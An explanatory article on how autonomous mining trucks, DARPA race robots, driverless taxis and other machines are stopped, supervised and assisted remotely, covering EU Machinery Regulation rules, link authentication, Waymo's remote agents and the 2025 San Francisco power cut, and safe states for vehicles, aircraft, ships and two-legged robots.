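Restarting a machine may be more dangerous than stopping it. Mining Monthly reports a collision at the Goonyella coal mine in Queensland after a loss of communication. The operator of a crewed excavator lowered its bucket to the ground and got out. Communication returned while the operator was walking back to the cab, and a driverless truck began to reverse towards the excavator. The operator climbed in but could not move the boom away in time. The truck damaged a hydraulic cylinder, but nobody was hurt.

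WorkSafe Western Australia's *Significant Incident Report No. 286* (2025) describes a near miss in May 2021 involving two driverless trucks. A trailer that provided wireless coverage had failed. The trucks still had their link, but they had stopped because other vehicles nearby had lost theirs and the system was keeping a "safety bubble" around those vehicles. Staff mistakenly believed that the trucks had lost communication and could not resume by themselves, so they sent two operators to board them and drive them away.

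Staff then switched off the vehicles in the area. When they switched off the last one that had lost communication, its bubble disappeared, and the trucks resumed their last command. The trucks sounded their horns twice and drove forward as the operators were about to board. One operator got into the cab and took control, while the other got out of the way as the second truck drove past.

The trucks had status lights, but the operators did not look at them. WorkSafe Western Australia suggests that earlier communication problems may have made the operators less alert to the hazard. If so, false stops can endanger people as well as reduce production, because people who often recover halted trucks may come to treat every halted truck as harmless.

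WorkSafe Western Australia called for robust networks, better training and a clear definition of the states in which people may approach a truck. It also suggested that mines consider moving halted trucks by remote control, so nobody has to walk up to them.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation addresses the same danger by requiring that neither the loss of a network connection nor its return create a hazard, and that the machine not start unexpectedly. The Regulation permits automatic restarts, which a designer could limit to short gaps in the connection. A truck that lost its link for two seconds could drive on, since nobody is likely to have climbed onto it in that time. After a gap of several minutes, a person would have to confirm that the area was clear. Most false stops would then require no human attention, and the rest would be those where someone might be standing by the wheels.

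### The DARPA races

In March 2004, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the military, held the Grand Challenge, a race for driverless vehicles through the Mojave Desert. DARPA's *Grand Challenge Rules*, from April 2003, barred teams from driving their vehicles remotely or sending them any signal along the route, and required teams to remove their remote-control equipment before the start. The vehicles could receive only public navigation signals, such as GPS, and a wireless stop signal from a system that DARPA supplied and operated.

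This stop had two modes. In normal mode, the vehicle's own computer promptly stopped it but left its systems on. The vehicle could continue when DARPA withdrew the signal. Disable mode was for a vehicle that was out of the race or had failed to respond to normal mode. It shut down the engine and anything else necessary to keep the vehicle still, and DARPA preferred it to latch.

Only disable mode was an emergency stop in the strict sense. Normal mode relied on the computer that might be at fault, and it ended without a reset at the vehicle, rather like the category 2 stop of a factory robot. But it let officials manage traffic without sending anyone into the desert to restart an engine. The rules also required a stop button within reach of a person standing anywhere around the vehicle, and a five-second warning sound before it moved.

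Even a pause could end a vehicle's race. According to DARPA's *Grand Challenge 2004 Final Report* (2004), officials paused the Digital Auto Drive team's vehicle at mile 6 to let a wrecker through. After the pause, a football-sized rock kept the vehicle from moving. It had been doing well, since no vehicle got further than 7.4 miles along the 142-mile route.

In the second race, in October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile route. Officials stopped one of them, the large truck TerraMax, in the desert at sunset and released it to continue at sunrise. In its report to Congress, DARPA (2006) called this the first recorded case of a ground vehicle operating autonomously for more than 24 hours. People intervened only to command the stop and the restart and to add five gallons of diesel.

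A crew in a pickup followed each of the 23 robots in DARPA's driverless race and could stop it, as could a command centre. *Stanley*, Thrun et al.'s paper on the winning robot, adds that officials paused slower robots so that faster ones could overtake. The radio and tracking network used towers on four hilltops spread over 500 square miles. More than 200 people worked on the event in its last two weeks, or almost nine for every robot, though some of them dealt with the press or closed roads. DARPA was testing whether vehicles could drive themselves, and it clearly paid for as much human oversight as it thought safety required.

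That attention did not always prevent contact. DARPA's 2007 Urban Challenge race put 11 robots on the streets of a former air base alongside cars driven by people. The MIT–Cornell study of a collision between two robots, by Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, reports that a driver again followed each robot and could pause or disable it by radio. In one incident, officials paused a robot called Knight Rider so that another, Ben, could pass. Ben's software was not prepared for a stopped vehicle in the lane it had to join, and Ben moved towards Knight Rider. Officials paused Ben in time. In another incident, the robots Caroline and Talos crept towards each other in an open area. Talos braked by itself but too late, and officials paused both robots only after they had touched.

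The links worked in both cases, so a better radio would have made no difference. Officials stopped Ben because they saw the danger soon enough, though their earlier pause had helped create it. Caroline and Talos had two people whose only job was to follow them, and those people did not stop the robots before they met.

DARPA later used a different kind of link for robots underground, where rock blocks radio signals. Its Subterranean Challenge required three levels of stop: each team's own wireless stop, a wireless stop operated by DARPA, and buttons on the robot. DARPA's *Transponder and Emergency Stop Integration Guide* (2019) describes the stop that DARPA operated. The receiver for this stop weighs 9 grams and stays in the "normal operation" state until it receives a stop command. The robot then has 30 seconds to halt. There is no heartbeat signal, so the robot keeps operating if the receiver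 gets no signal.

Letting robots continue without a signal was probably sensible in a tunnel, because robots that halted whenever they lost contact with DARPA might not have got past the first bend. DARPA wanted its stop mainly to let staff enter the course safely after a run, so they could wait for a robot to halt before walking up to it. But the design has the same weakness as the simple transmitter, because a robot keeps going if its receiver's antenna breaks. The stop latches, but restarting the radio clears it, so a loose power wire could release a stopped robot. The on-board buttons and the team's own stop had to cover such faults.

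Wireless stops remain a normal part of robot contests. DARPA kept the three levels for its later Triage Challenge, and the rules for the 2026 European robot trials include a section on wireless stops (ELROB, 2025).

### Remote supervision in EU law

DARPA could afford to assign a crew to every robot, but a quarry that did so would save no money by removing the drivers. The Machinery Regulation allows much less supervision, and its rules for mobile machines are in part 3 of Annex III.

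Section 3.1.1 defines *autonomous mobile machinery* as mobile machinery with a mode in which all its essential safety functions work "without permanent interaction of an operator". A *supervisor* is the person responsible for supervising the machinery. The *supervisory function* is "remote non permanent surveillance" through a device that receives information or alerts and can send the machine "limited orders". A quarry truck's supervisor may therefore look away, do other work or supervise several trucks.

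Under Section 3.2.4, the supervisor may stop the machine, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The supervisory function must not allow anything else, so the supervisor cannot use it to drive the truck remotely through its ordinary work. The machine must also give the supervisor enough information for a complete and accurate view of its operation and movement, and alert them to dangerous or unforeseen situations that call for intervention.

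The section ends by requiring that the machine be unable to operate when the supervisory function is not active. The equipment must therefore stay active whenever the machine is operating, even though the supervisor doesn't have to watch continuously. A heartbeat signal is a natural way to meet this requirement, because the machine has to detect when the function is lost.

Section 3.3.3 of the Regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, if it receives a stop signal, if it detects a fault in a safety-related part, or if "no validation signal is detected within a specified time". The Regulation does not set that time, so the manufacturer has to choose it for each machine, weighing false stops against the extra distance the machine would travel before stopping.

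A heartbeat signal shows that the transmitter and the link are working, but not that the supervisor is awake or even in the room. The transmitter could keep sending "run" to a hundred trucks while the only person in the control room slept. A designer could make the supervisor press a key every few minutes to keep the signal going, but this would bring back some of the constant attention that the Regulation lets people avoid. People can also learn to press the key without looking at the screen.

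Section 3.3 of the Regulation instead requires the control system of autonomous mobile machinery to perform the safety functions by itself, even when a supervisor gives it orders. If the supervisor tells a truck to pull into a lay-by where someone is standing, the truck must still protect that person. Section 3.3.3 also requires the machine to work inside an enclosed and protected zone, or to carry devices that detect people, animals and other obstacles, or both if the risks require it. Remote supervision, like an emergency stop, is therefore a backup to safeguards on the site.

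The supervisory function may let the supervisor order the machine to start, move or stop only when the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or indirectly, and when the protective devices are working. This is an obvious precaution for starting or moving a truck, but applying it to stopping is awkward. Read literally, the rule would disable the supervisor's stop button when a camera failed, which could be just when the supervisor wanted to use it. The sensible way to comply is to treat a failed camera as a loss of the supervisory function, so that the truck stops by itself. The separate rule that an emergency stop must be available at all times is another reason not to block the button.

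### Stops and intruders

A wireless link that lets an operator stop a machine may also let someone else stop it or block the operator's stop command. After an unwanted stop, the truck blocks the road and staff have to go out to recover it. A false "run" message is worse, because it could keep a truck moving after a worker has pressed the stop button.

The usual protection is *authentication*, which means checking who sent a message. The transmitter and the receiver share a secret key, which is a long number. The transmitter combines the key with the contents of each message to calculate a short code. The receiver does the same calculation and accepts the message only if the codes match. Someone without the key cannot calculate the right code for a new message. Resending a recorded message fails too, because each message includes the time it was sent and the receiver rejects old ones.

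Section 3.3 of the Regulation requires remote-controlled machinery to respond only to signals from the intended control units. Each unit must clearly identify the machine it controls and affect only that machine. In the quarry that Javed and colleagues describe, a person with the handheld remote control can likewise manoeuvre only one carrier at a time. Such limits guard against both mistakes and intruders, and reduce the damage that anyone could do with a stolen control unit.

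Designers have to decide whether a machine should obey a stop command from a sender it cannot identify. A slow warehouse cart probably should, since a needless stop does little harm and checking the sender could block a needed stop if the keys were mixed up. DARPA, however, gave each team in its underground robot competition a separate encryption key so that only DARPA could send the stop, because stray stop signals could spoil a team's scored run. The case for checking the sender is even stronger where a sudden stop could injure someone.

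Authentication does not prevent jamming. Anyone who can block the radio signal can stop a truck that halts when it loses contact, even if its messages are authenticated. A truck designed to keep going would instead be left running with no remote stop. Most designers of ground vehicles would rather accept the halt. They can limit the damage by adding a second radio path and making sure a halted truck is easy and safe to recover.

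Authentication also does not prevent an authorized person from making a bad decision. At the Western Australian mine, staff were authorized to switch off the vehicles whose "safety bubble" was holding the trucks. WorkSafe Western Australia listed the ability of personnel to override functions designed as critical safety controls as a contributory cause. Its remedy was to assess the risk before anyone may use such an override, which applies to both loyal staff and intruders.

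A manufacturer may also keep its own access to a machine. In 2025 Ruter, which runs public transport in and around Oslo, tested two electric buses inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese maker Yutong and the other a three-year-old bus from the Dutch maker VDL. According to Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses*, Yutong had direct digital access to its bus for software updates and diagnostics, including access to the control system for the battery and power supply. In theory, the manufacturer could therefore stop the bus or disable it. The VDL bus could not receive remote software updates.

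Fortune (2025) reported that the test showed Yutong "could remotely turn [the buses] off". This goes slightly further than Ruter, which said the access could "in theory" be exploited and did not report that anyone had shut down a bus this way. Yutong rejected the claim. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, the company said it updates buses only with the operator's explicit approval, and that the updates cover comfort, interface and diagnostic functions and do not affect vehicle control. Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* criticised the comparison with the older VDL bus because that bus had no further online capabilities to test.

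The dispute is only partly about whether Yutong would misuse its access to the buses. Ruter's concern would hold even if Yutong never did, because an intruder who took over the update system might gain the same control. Experts had found weaknesses in an update platform that Yutong and other companies use, and the provider fixed them after receiving the report. Nahverkehrspraxis reports that Ruter has about 300 Yutong buses, and a single fault in a shared system could affect all of them at once.

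Ruter's remedies keep the final decision local. It is developing firewalls, will set stricter security requirements for buying buses, and is working with the authorities on national rules. It can also delay signals to a bus so that its staff can inspect updates before they arrive. All this is fairly easy on the present buses because their critical functions have only one outside connection. Ruter warns that the risk will grow as buses gain driver support and autonomy, unless operators protect them first.

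The Machinery Regulation will impose similar duties on manufacturers of the machines it covers, which do not include ordinary buses. Control systems must withstand reasonably foreseeable attacks by third parties that could create a hazard. Connecting a remote device must not make a machine dangerous. The machine must also collect evidence of any intervention in its safety-critical software, legitimate or not, so that investigators can later see what changed.

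Ruter can isolate its buses because each one has a driver with a brake pedal. On a driverless bus, cutting the outside connection would also cut off the remote operator, and delaying every signal for inspection would delay the stop command too. The bus company would need to send stop commands and updates over separate links, so that staff could hold back a suspicious update for a day and still stop the bus within a second.

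## Remote driving, remote assistance and the number of operators

The remote operator of a driverless bus or taxi must be able to do more than stop it. Passengers want to get moving again, and sometimes the vehicle's software cannot work out how. The operator may then drive the vehicle remotely, or provide remote assistance while the vehicle drives itself.

Remote driving occupies one person for as long as it lasts. Remote assistance may take a few seconds, after which the same person can help another vehicle. A company that wants few operators therefore has a strong reason to choose assistance, but the labour saved depends on how often the vehicles need help and whether they need it at the same time.

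### Driving through a delay

A remote driver watches video from the car's cameras and sends commands back over a mobile network, with a delay in both directions. If the latency is *L* seconds each way and the car moves at speed *v*, the car travels 2*vL* between something appearing in front of the camera and the driver's command arriving, even if the driver reacts instantly. At 30 miles an hour, or 13.4 metres per second, a latency of 150 milliseconds each way adds 4 metres to the stopping distance, and 250 milliseconds adds 6.7 metres.

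In February 2026 Edward Markey, a US senator from Massachusetts, asked seven developers of driverless vehicles how they use remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on the results, cites research suggesting that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous.

The senator's office also published the companies' replies, in which most of the companies rule out remote driving altogether. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's remote staff give its driverless trucks information or advice, much as a dispatcher does for a human driver, and that nobody can drive the trucks remotely.

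Tesla is the exception. According to its reply, an operator may, as a last resort, take direct control of a car that has stopped in a bad place, so that it can be moved before someone reaches it. The car must be stationary first, and its software then limits it to 10 miles an hour. At that speed, a delay of 150 milliseconds each way adds only 1.3 metres to the stopping distance.

Waymo, which runs the largest American fleet of driverless taxis, says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool for getting a stopped car off a fast road. A specially trained agent can prompt the car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. This is close to remote driving, because a person decides when the car moves and roughly where. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

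### One request for assistance

A Waymo taxi might find a removal van across its lane and a worker in the road waving an arm, which could mean "come past" or "stay back". The car sends a request to remote assistance. It may do this even when it could confidently proceed, as an extra safeguard. Waymo's system assigns the request to an available agent who has passed the certification test for that kind of question. The agent studies the scene and replies, perhaps by suggesting a path around the van.

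Meanwhile, the car keeps making its own decisions. Ryan McNamara, Waymo's head of operations, says in the company's reply to the senator that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests by itself before an agent answers. The van may drive away, for example. Answers arrive on average within seconds of the request. The car checks each answer against what its sensors detect at that moment, and can follow the advice, delay it or reject it. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it.

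The agent then returns to a shared pool and takes the next request, which may come from a car in another city. No agent watches a particular car between requests. McNamara, a former naval aviator, therefore rejects a comparison with aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end.

Other companies divide the work a little differently. Motional's car comes to a safe stop and sends a remote agent a proposed plan along with the question. The agent can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get past a blocked pick-up area. Zoox's staff monitor the fleet but give guidance only when a car requests it.

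The companies also have to plan for an agent who never answers. Aurora says its truck would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Motional's car stays stopped in a minimal risk condition if nobody can resolve the problem remotely, and the company may send someone to it.

### Whether a car that needs help is autonomous

Waymo argues that its driving software, not its remote agents, controls the car's movement. The company's *Advice, not control* (2026) describes agents as a source of information that the software can use or reject. The car steers, brakes and avoids collisions whether or not anybody answers. After Waymo's safety chief told the Senate about agents in the Philippines, the newsletter Changing Lanes defended the company and added that remote assistance is neither new nor particularly interesting to anyone who follows the industry.

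Markey is more concerned with how often people help. His office argues that if agents frequently guide the cars through difficulties, the cars still rely heavily on human intervention, even if nobody steers them remotely. Markey (2026) accepted in a letter to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, that remote assistance is "not inherently unsafe" and may be an important backup. He objected that companies advertise full autonomy while withholding the information needed to judge that claim.

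Both arguments have merit because they concern different things. A car could do all its own steering and still need an agent's answer at every junction, and a few cars like that would keep the agent busy all day. If a car needed only one answer a week, it would take up almost none of the agent's time, though that answer might matter a great deal.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith instead judges a car's level of automation by what it does while it waits for remote assistance. On the Society of Automotive Engineers' scale, a level 4 car must reach a safe state without human help, while a level 3 car may depend on a person ready to take over. Smith would accept a car as level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits. If it just pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not, he considers it arguably level 3. This is a better test than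 whether the remote agent has a steering wheel, because it shows whether the car can stay safe without a response.

### What the seven companies disclosed

Markey's office asked where the agents work, what qualifications they have, how long signals take to reach them and how often they intervene. The answers about location and latency varied widely:

| Company | Where agents work | One-way latency |
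|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Texas and Pennsylvania | Not given |
| May Mobility | Michigan | 100–140 ms; 500 ms at worst |
| Motional | Nevada | 300 ms from car to agent, 80 ms back |
| Nuro | United States | 200 ms |
| Tesla | Texas and California | Not given |
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Median of 150 ms for US centres and 250 ms for those abroad |
| Zoox | United States | 333 ms at worst |

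About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. The other companies require a US licence, except for a few Motional agents who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Markey's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one because traffic rules vary. This worry is reasonable for an agent who has to interpret a road sign, but an agent checking whether a passenger has left rubbish on the seat has little need for a licence. Waymo reserves its most complex tasks, such as dealing with collisions, for a team based entirely in the United States.

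The office also objects to the longer latency from the Philippines, but its case here is weaker. The difference is a tenth of a second in each direction, while the agent takes seconds to study the scene and answer. An extra tenth of a second could be dangerous in remote driving, but *Remote Back Seat Operators* acknowledges that no research has established what latency makes remote assistance dangerous. The time the agent takes to answer is a greater danger than the latency, and the companies said much less about it.

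None of the seven companies would disclose how often agents intervene. Waymo called the figure a trade secret. May Mobility said that its numbers change quickly and could mislead, because companies count differently. Motional came closest to answering, saying that help with unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now. The kind of help its cars need has changed, but Motional did not give the total number of interactions, so it is unclear whether they need help less often.

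Waymo has published enough to calculate an upper limit on the time its agents spend on each ride. As of 17 February 2026, it had about 70 agents on duty worldwide at any time and a fleet of about 3,000 cars, or about 43 cars per agent. Those cars provided more than 400,000 rides a week. Seventy agents working around the clock supply 11,760 hours of labour a week, so even if they were never idle, they could spend no more than about 106 seconds on each ride on average. That is far too little time to drive the cars remotely, but it is enough for three 30-second requests on every ride, so these figures don't show that the cars seldom need help.

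These figures are now dated. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reported in August that Waymo was deploying cars in 15 US cities. In November, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* (St-Pierre, 2026) described 2,895 cars under investigation as nearly three-quarters of the company's own vehicles, which implies a fleet of roughly 3,900. The number of agents may not have grown with the fleet, since Waymo told Markey that its cars were making fewer requests per mile over time and that it would adjust its staffing accordingly.

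### A wrong answer in Austin

All seven companies assured Markey's office that their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but an incident in Austin, Texas, suggests that the vehicles may not always be able to.

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal accident investigator. Shortly before eight in the morning on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. Its red lights were flashing and it had extended both stop arms, so Texas law required traffic in both directions to wait. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

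The car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove on past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally, some before the Waymo car and one after it, but nobody crashed.

The car had stopped correctly, and the agent's wrong answer caused it to move again. The software could reject advice, but this gave little protection because the agent had supplied the fact it was unsure of. A car can check a suggested path against its sensor data and detect a cyclist in the way, but it cannot easily check a yes-or-no answer about a scene when that data is already ambiguous. With enough confidence in its own reading to overrule the agent, the software would have had little need to request help.

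Markey's office asked whether a slow link or an unlicensed agent might explain the error. A slow link is unlikely to be the explanation, because Waymo's median latency from its US centres is 150 milliseconds and, according to the NTSB, the stop arms were still extended when the car set off. In its March account, the NTSB did not report what licence the agent held or what the agent could see, and it had not yet determined a probable cause.

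The mistaken "no" sent the car past children who were boarding, whereas a mistaken "yes" would have needlessly held an empty car behind a bus. A designer could therefore require a second agent to confirm any "no", though this would double the staff time for that question.

Human error explains only some of Waymo's trouble with school buses. The company had already recalled 3,067 cars in December 2025 to correct software that could let them pass a stopped school bus. Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA is examining whether the update was adequate, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing it. According to St-Pierre, Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March 2026.

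Agents also do useful work that a stop button cannot. The NTSB reports that after a Waymo car hit a student in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb.

### How many machines one person can help

Robotics researchers have a simple way to estimate *fan-out*, the number of machines one operator can manage. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, base the estimate on two times. *Neglect time* is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after a person stops attending to it, and *interaction time* is how long the person then needs to get it working well again.

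Suppose a robot works alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of help. In each 10-minute cycle it takes up a tenth of the operator's time, so the operator can manage 10 such robots by helping them in turn. In general, a robot takes up this fraction of the operator's time:

interaction time / (interaction time + neglect time).

Dividing 1 by that fraction gives the number of machines per operator:

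fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1.

The 1 at the end stands for the robot that the operator is helping while the others run. A remotely driven car soon needs another command, so neglect time is close to zero and the fan-out is about 1.

The formula shows that designers can save labour by making robots that need help less often or by making each intervention shorter. But Olsen and Goodrich point out that a designer can lengthen a robot's neglect time just by slowing it down, which doesn't help if the aim is to reach a destination. They also warn that a more capable robot may need more elaborate instructions, and the longer interactions could cancel out the gain.

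Interaction time includes choosing which robot to help, understanding its situation, planning what it should do and expressing the plan in a form the robot can use. With more robots, the choice is harder and the operator is less familiar with each one. Olsen and Goodrich think that, however good the robots are, the effort of understanding each new situation is probably the main limit on fan-out (the number of robots one operator can control at once).

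Waymo's shared pool removes the first of these tasks because software assigns each request. It does not help with the second, since every agent joins a scene that began before the request arrived. Olsen and Goodrich suggest that automatic selection may lengthen the second task, because the operator does not know why the system picked that robot.

Later researchers found that such estimates tend to be too high. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) trace part of the error to neglect time, a measure that does not separate how long a robot can work alone from how long a person believes it can. A nervous operator checks on robots that are doing well and so manages fewer robots overall. Waymo's system avoids this loss because its agents wait for requests. But Waymo's cars, like any system that has to call for help itself, cannot report failures they do not detect.

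The older formulas are also limited because they assume that people and machines interact one to one, according to *A Predictive Model for Understanding and Enhancing Scalability of Human-Multi-Agent Teams* (2025), a doctoral dissertation. When a pool of agents serves thousands of cars, the cars queue for help, so the length of the wait matters as well as the average number of cars per agent.

### Waymo's fleet with invented request rates

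Waymo keeps its real request rates secret, so the rates below are invented. The fleet of 3,000 cars and the staff of 70 agents are Waymo's figures from February 2026. For simplicity, we assume that every car is on the road and that any agent can answer any request.

| Invented workload | Fan-out | Agents needed for 3,000 cars | Result with 70 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-second request per car in every hour | 120 | 25 | About 45 agents free at any moment |
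| A 60-second request after every hour of driving | 61 | 49 | About 21 agents free at any moment |
| A 60-second request after every 10 minutes of driving | 11 | 273 | Average wait of about 32 minutes |

The first workload adds up to 3,000 × 30 seconds, or 25 hours of help in every hour, which keeps 25 agents busy. A company would need more than 25 because, by chance, some requests arrive close together. The average wait would be about 23 seconds with 26 agents and less than 2 seconds with 30. These figures assume that the cars' problems are unrelated, so that requests arrive independently, and that requests vary in length as in standard queueing theory.

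In the third workload, there are more requests than the staff can answer. Each agent can give 60 one-minute answers an hour, so 70 agents can answer 4,200 requests an hour. With 3,000 cars, each car gets an answer about every 43 minutes. It spends 10 of those minutes driving, 1 getting help and the other 32 waiting. At any moment, about 700 cars are driving, 70 are getting help and 2,230 are waiting.

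Adding cars to such a fleet provides almost no extra rides. Seventy agents with a fan-out of 11 can keep 770 cars in service, so the company could send the other 2,230 back to their depots and provide almost as many rides. Keeping those cars on the road only lengthens the queue for help, and each car takes up space while it waits.

Hiring enough agents for the worst hour would be expensive. To answer the third workload promptly, Waymo would need more than 273 agents on duty, and about 250 of them would be idle whenever demand returned to the first workload. The few spare agents on duty on an ordinary day are enough only if the cars do not all run into trouble at the same time.

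### The San Francisco power cut

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. Waymo had hundreds of cars there. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but that they sometimes first asked a remote agent for a "confirmation check". Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had far fewer cars.

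The cars coped at first, but Chinmay Jain, a Waymo product director, told city supervisors at a hearing in March 2026 that the difficulty grew as the power cut lasted into the evening. According to The Voice of San Francisco, more and more cars requested remote assistance checks as they reached more junctions where the traffic lights were out, until the requests overloaded the agents. Waymo says that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the spike in requests created a backlog, and the slow answers added to the congestion.

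In January, Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reported that Waymo had withheld the number of long stops at a meeting with California's regulator. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) reported that officials at the March hearing cited Waymo data showing nearly 1,600 stoppages of at least two minutes. That is about one for every four or five dark signals the cars crossed, although some of the stops may have happened elsewhere. According to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to retrieve Waymo cars manually at least 63 times, and at least three cars hindered emergency services. Waymo suspended its service on the evening of the outage and resumed it the following afternoon.

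Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, blamed Waymo's management more than its cars. He told Fortune (2025) that this was an "operational management failure", because the company could not deal with so many cars needing help at once, and that it should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. Queueing arithmetic supports his view, because once requests exceed what the agents can answer, every extra car on the road lengthens the wait for the rest. Pausing part of the fleet early therefore loses few rides and prevents many stoppages.

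The backlog may not have been the only cause. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut also knocked out mobile networks, and a car with no signal cannot receive an answer however many agents are free. Smith raised this possibility too. He also suggested that the cars might have rejected the agents' suggestions, or that Waymo might have had a poor system for sorting and assigning requests. He noticed that some cars were blocking others. If agents take requests in order of arrival, they may spend time on a car that cannot move until someone frees the one in front.

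Waymo's main remedy is to have its cars make fewer requests. It can now tell the whole fleet about a regional power cut, and Jain said cars that meet dark traffic lights then "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance". In the invented example, if each car needed help after every hour of driving instead of every 10 minutes, the fan-out would rise from 11 to 61. The same 70 agents could then support 4,270 cars, more than the whole fleet. Waymo also told supervisors that it had created a triage system to put the most important problems first, which could help with cars that block each other.

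The drawback is that the cars lose a human check in unusual conditions, where it seems most valuable. Waymo was right to drop the checks at dark signals if agents nearly always agreed with the car, because the checks then added delay and little safety. But if agents often corrected the car, dropping the checks shifts some risk to other people at the junction. Markey asked the companies what proportion of requests led a person to change the car's plan, and Waymo declined to say. Without that figure, outsiders can't tell which is the case.

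A message about power cuts also does not cover other emergencies. An earthquake or a flood would leave hundreds of cars needing help with other problems at once, perhaps with the mobile network down as well, and no list of instructions can anticipate all of them. The company could prepare for a wider range of emergencies by monitoring the queue for agents. If the average wait passed, say, one minute, it could stop accepting new rides and tell cars that were still moving freely to finish their trips and park. That would reduce requests without anyone having to identify the cause first. At the March hearing, Waymo would not tell supervisors its ratio of operators to cars or when it would be able to respond faster, so the city cannot calculate how large an emergency Waymo's agents could handle.

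## When stopping is dangerous

During the San Francisco power cut, people had to go out and retrieve some of the cars that had stopped and were waiting for remote agents. Although stopping ends the danger from some machines, it creates a new danger with others, so their designers have to find a different safe state.

A lathe is easy to stop safely because it is bolted to the floor and nearly all its danger comes from the motor that spins the metal workpiece. Once the spindle is still, the lathe can be left unattended for a week. But if hydraulic pressure grips the workpiece, the grip must hold after the stop command until the spindle stops, or the lathe will throw the workpiece across the room.

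Stopping a lathe is safe because cutting the power removes the energy that could hurt someone, and nothing is about to run into it. Cars, aircraft, ships and two-legged robots each lack at least one of these advantages.

| Machine | What happens if it just loses power | Usable safe state | Functions that must survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a live lane | It rolls to a halt in front of other traffic | Parked on the shoulder or in a side street | Brakes, steering, lights, and enough sensing to find a clear path |
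| Aircraft | It glides or falls | Stopped on the ground at a suitable place | Flight controls, navigation, speed and height sensors, usually an engine |
| Ship in a current | It drifts | At anchor, or held in position by its thrusters | Electrical power, steering, propulsion and positioning, or an anchor that holds |
| Two-legged robot | It falls over | Sitting or kneeling, with the power then off | Joint motors, balance sensors, controller and battery |

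### Cars, aircraft and ships

The Society of Automotive Engineers defines a minimal risk condition as a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. "Minimal" means the lowest risk available, which may still be high. A car that can brake but not steer, for example, may have no safer option than stopping in the middle lane.

The simplest way for an autonomous car to stop is to brake in a straight line, which needs almost no information about the road but takes the car out of its lane on a bend. Stopping within the lane also needs steering and a view of the lane markings. ISO 23793-1, a 2024 standard on these manoeuvres, covers both kinds of stop. To reach the shoulder, the car must also find a gap in the traffic and check that nobody is standing there.

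An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land. Garmin, which makes aircraft electronics, sells a system called Autoland for small aircraft. If the pilot collapses, a passenger can press a button, and the system chooses an airport based on weather, fuel and runway length. It then flies there, which may take half an hour, broadcasts its planned landing by radio, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. In December 2025, a twin-engine King Air that had lost cabin pressure landed near Denver under Autoland's control. Its two pilots were conscious and left the system in control.

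A small drone has more choices. It can hover, land where it is, fly home or, as a last resort, stop its motors and open a parachute. Hovering drains the battery, and landing where it is may put the drone on a motorway. If it cut its motors whenever its heartbeat signal failed, as a quarry truck cuts its drive, it would fall on whatever was below.

A ship without power keeps moving too. A current of 1 metre per second carries it 600 metres in ten minutes, and its rudder does little once water stops flowing past it. In March 2024 the container ship *Dali* lost electrical power as it left Baltimore. The crew dropped an anchor, but the ship still hit the Francis Scott Key Bridge, which collapsed and killed six road workers. The *Dali* had a full crew and a pilot aboard. The problem was that they had lost the functions they needed to stop the ship somewhere safe, not that they weren't paying attention.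 In open water the same failure might have caused only a few hours' delay.

### Robots that need power to balance

On a factory robot arm, a category 0 stop cuts the motor power at once and brakes hold the joints. A two-legged robot that gets the same command falls over, even if its joints lock, unless its weight is balanced over its feet.

Suppose the robot weighs 65 kilograms and its centre of mass is 1 metre above the floor. The energy it can release by falling is its mass times gravity times that height:

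65 × 9.8 × 1 ≈ 640 joules.

The robot's energy equals that of a 320-kilogram cart moving at 2 metres per second. Cutting the power stops the motor from driving the cart, but it releases the robot's energy, which can injure anyone standing beside it.

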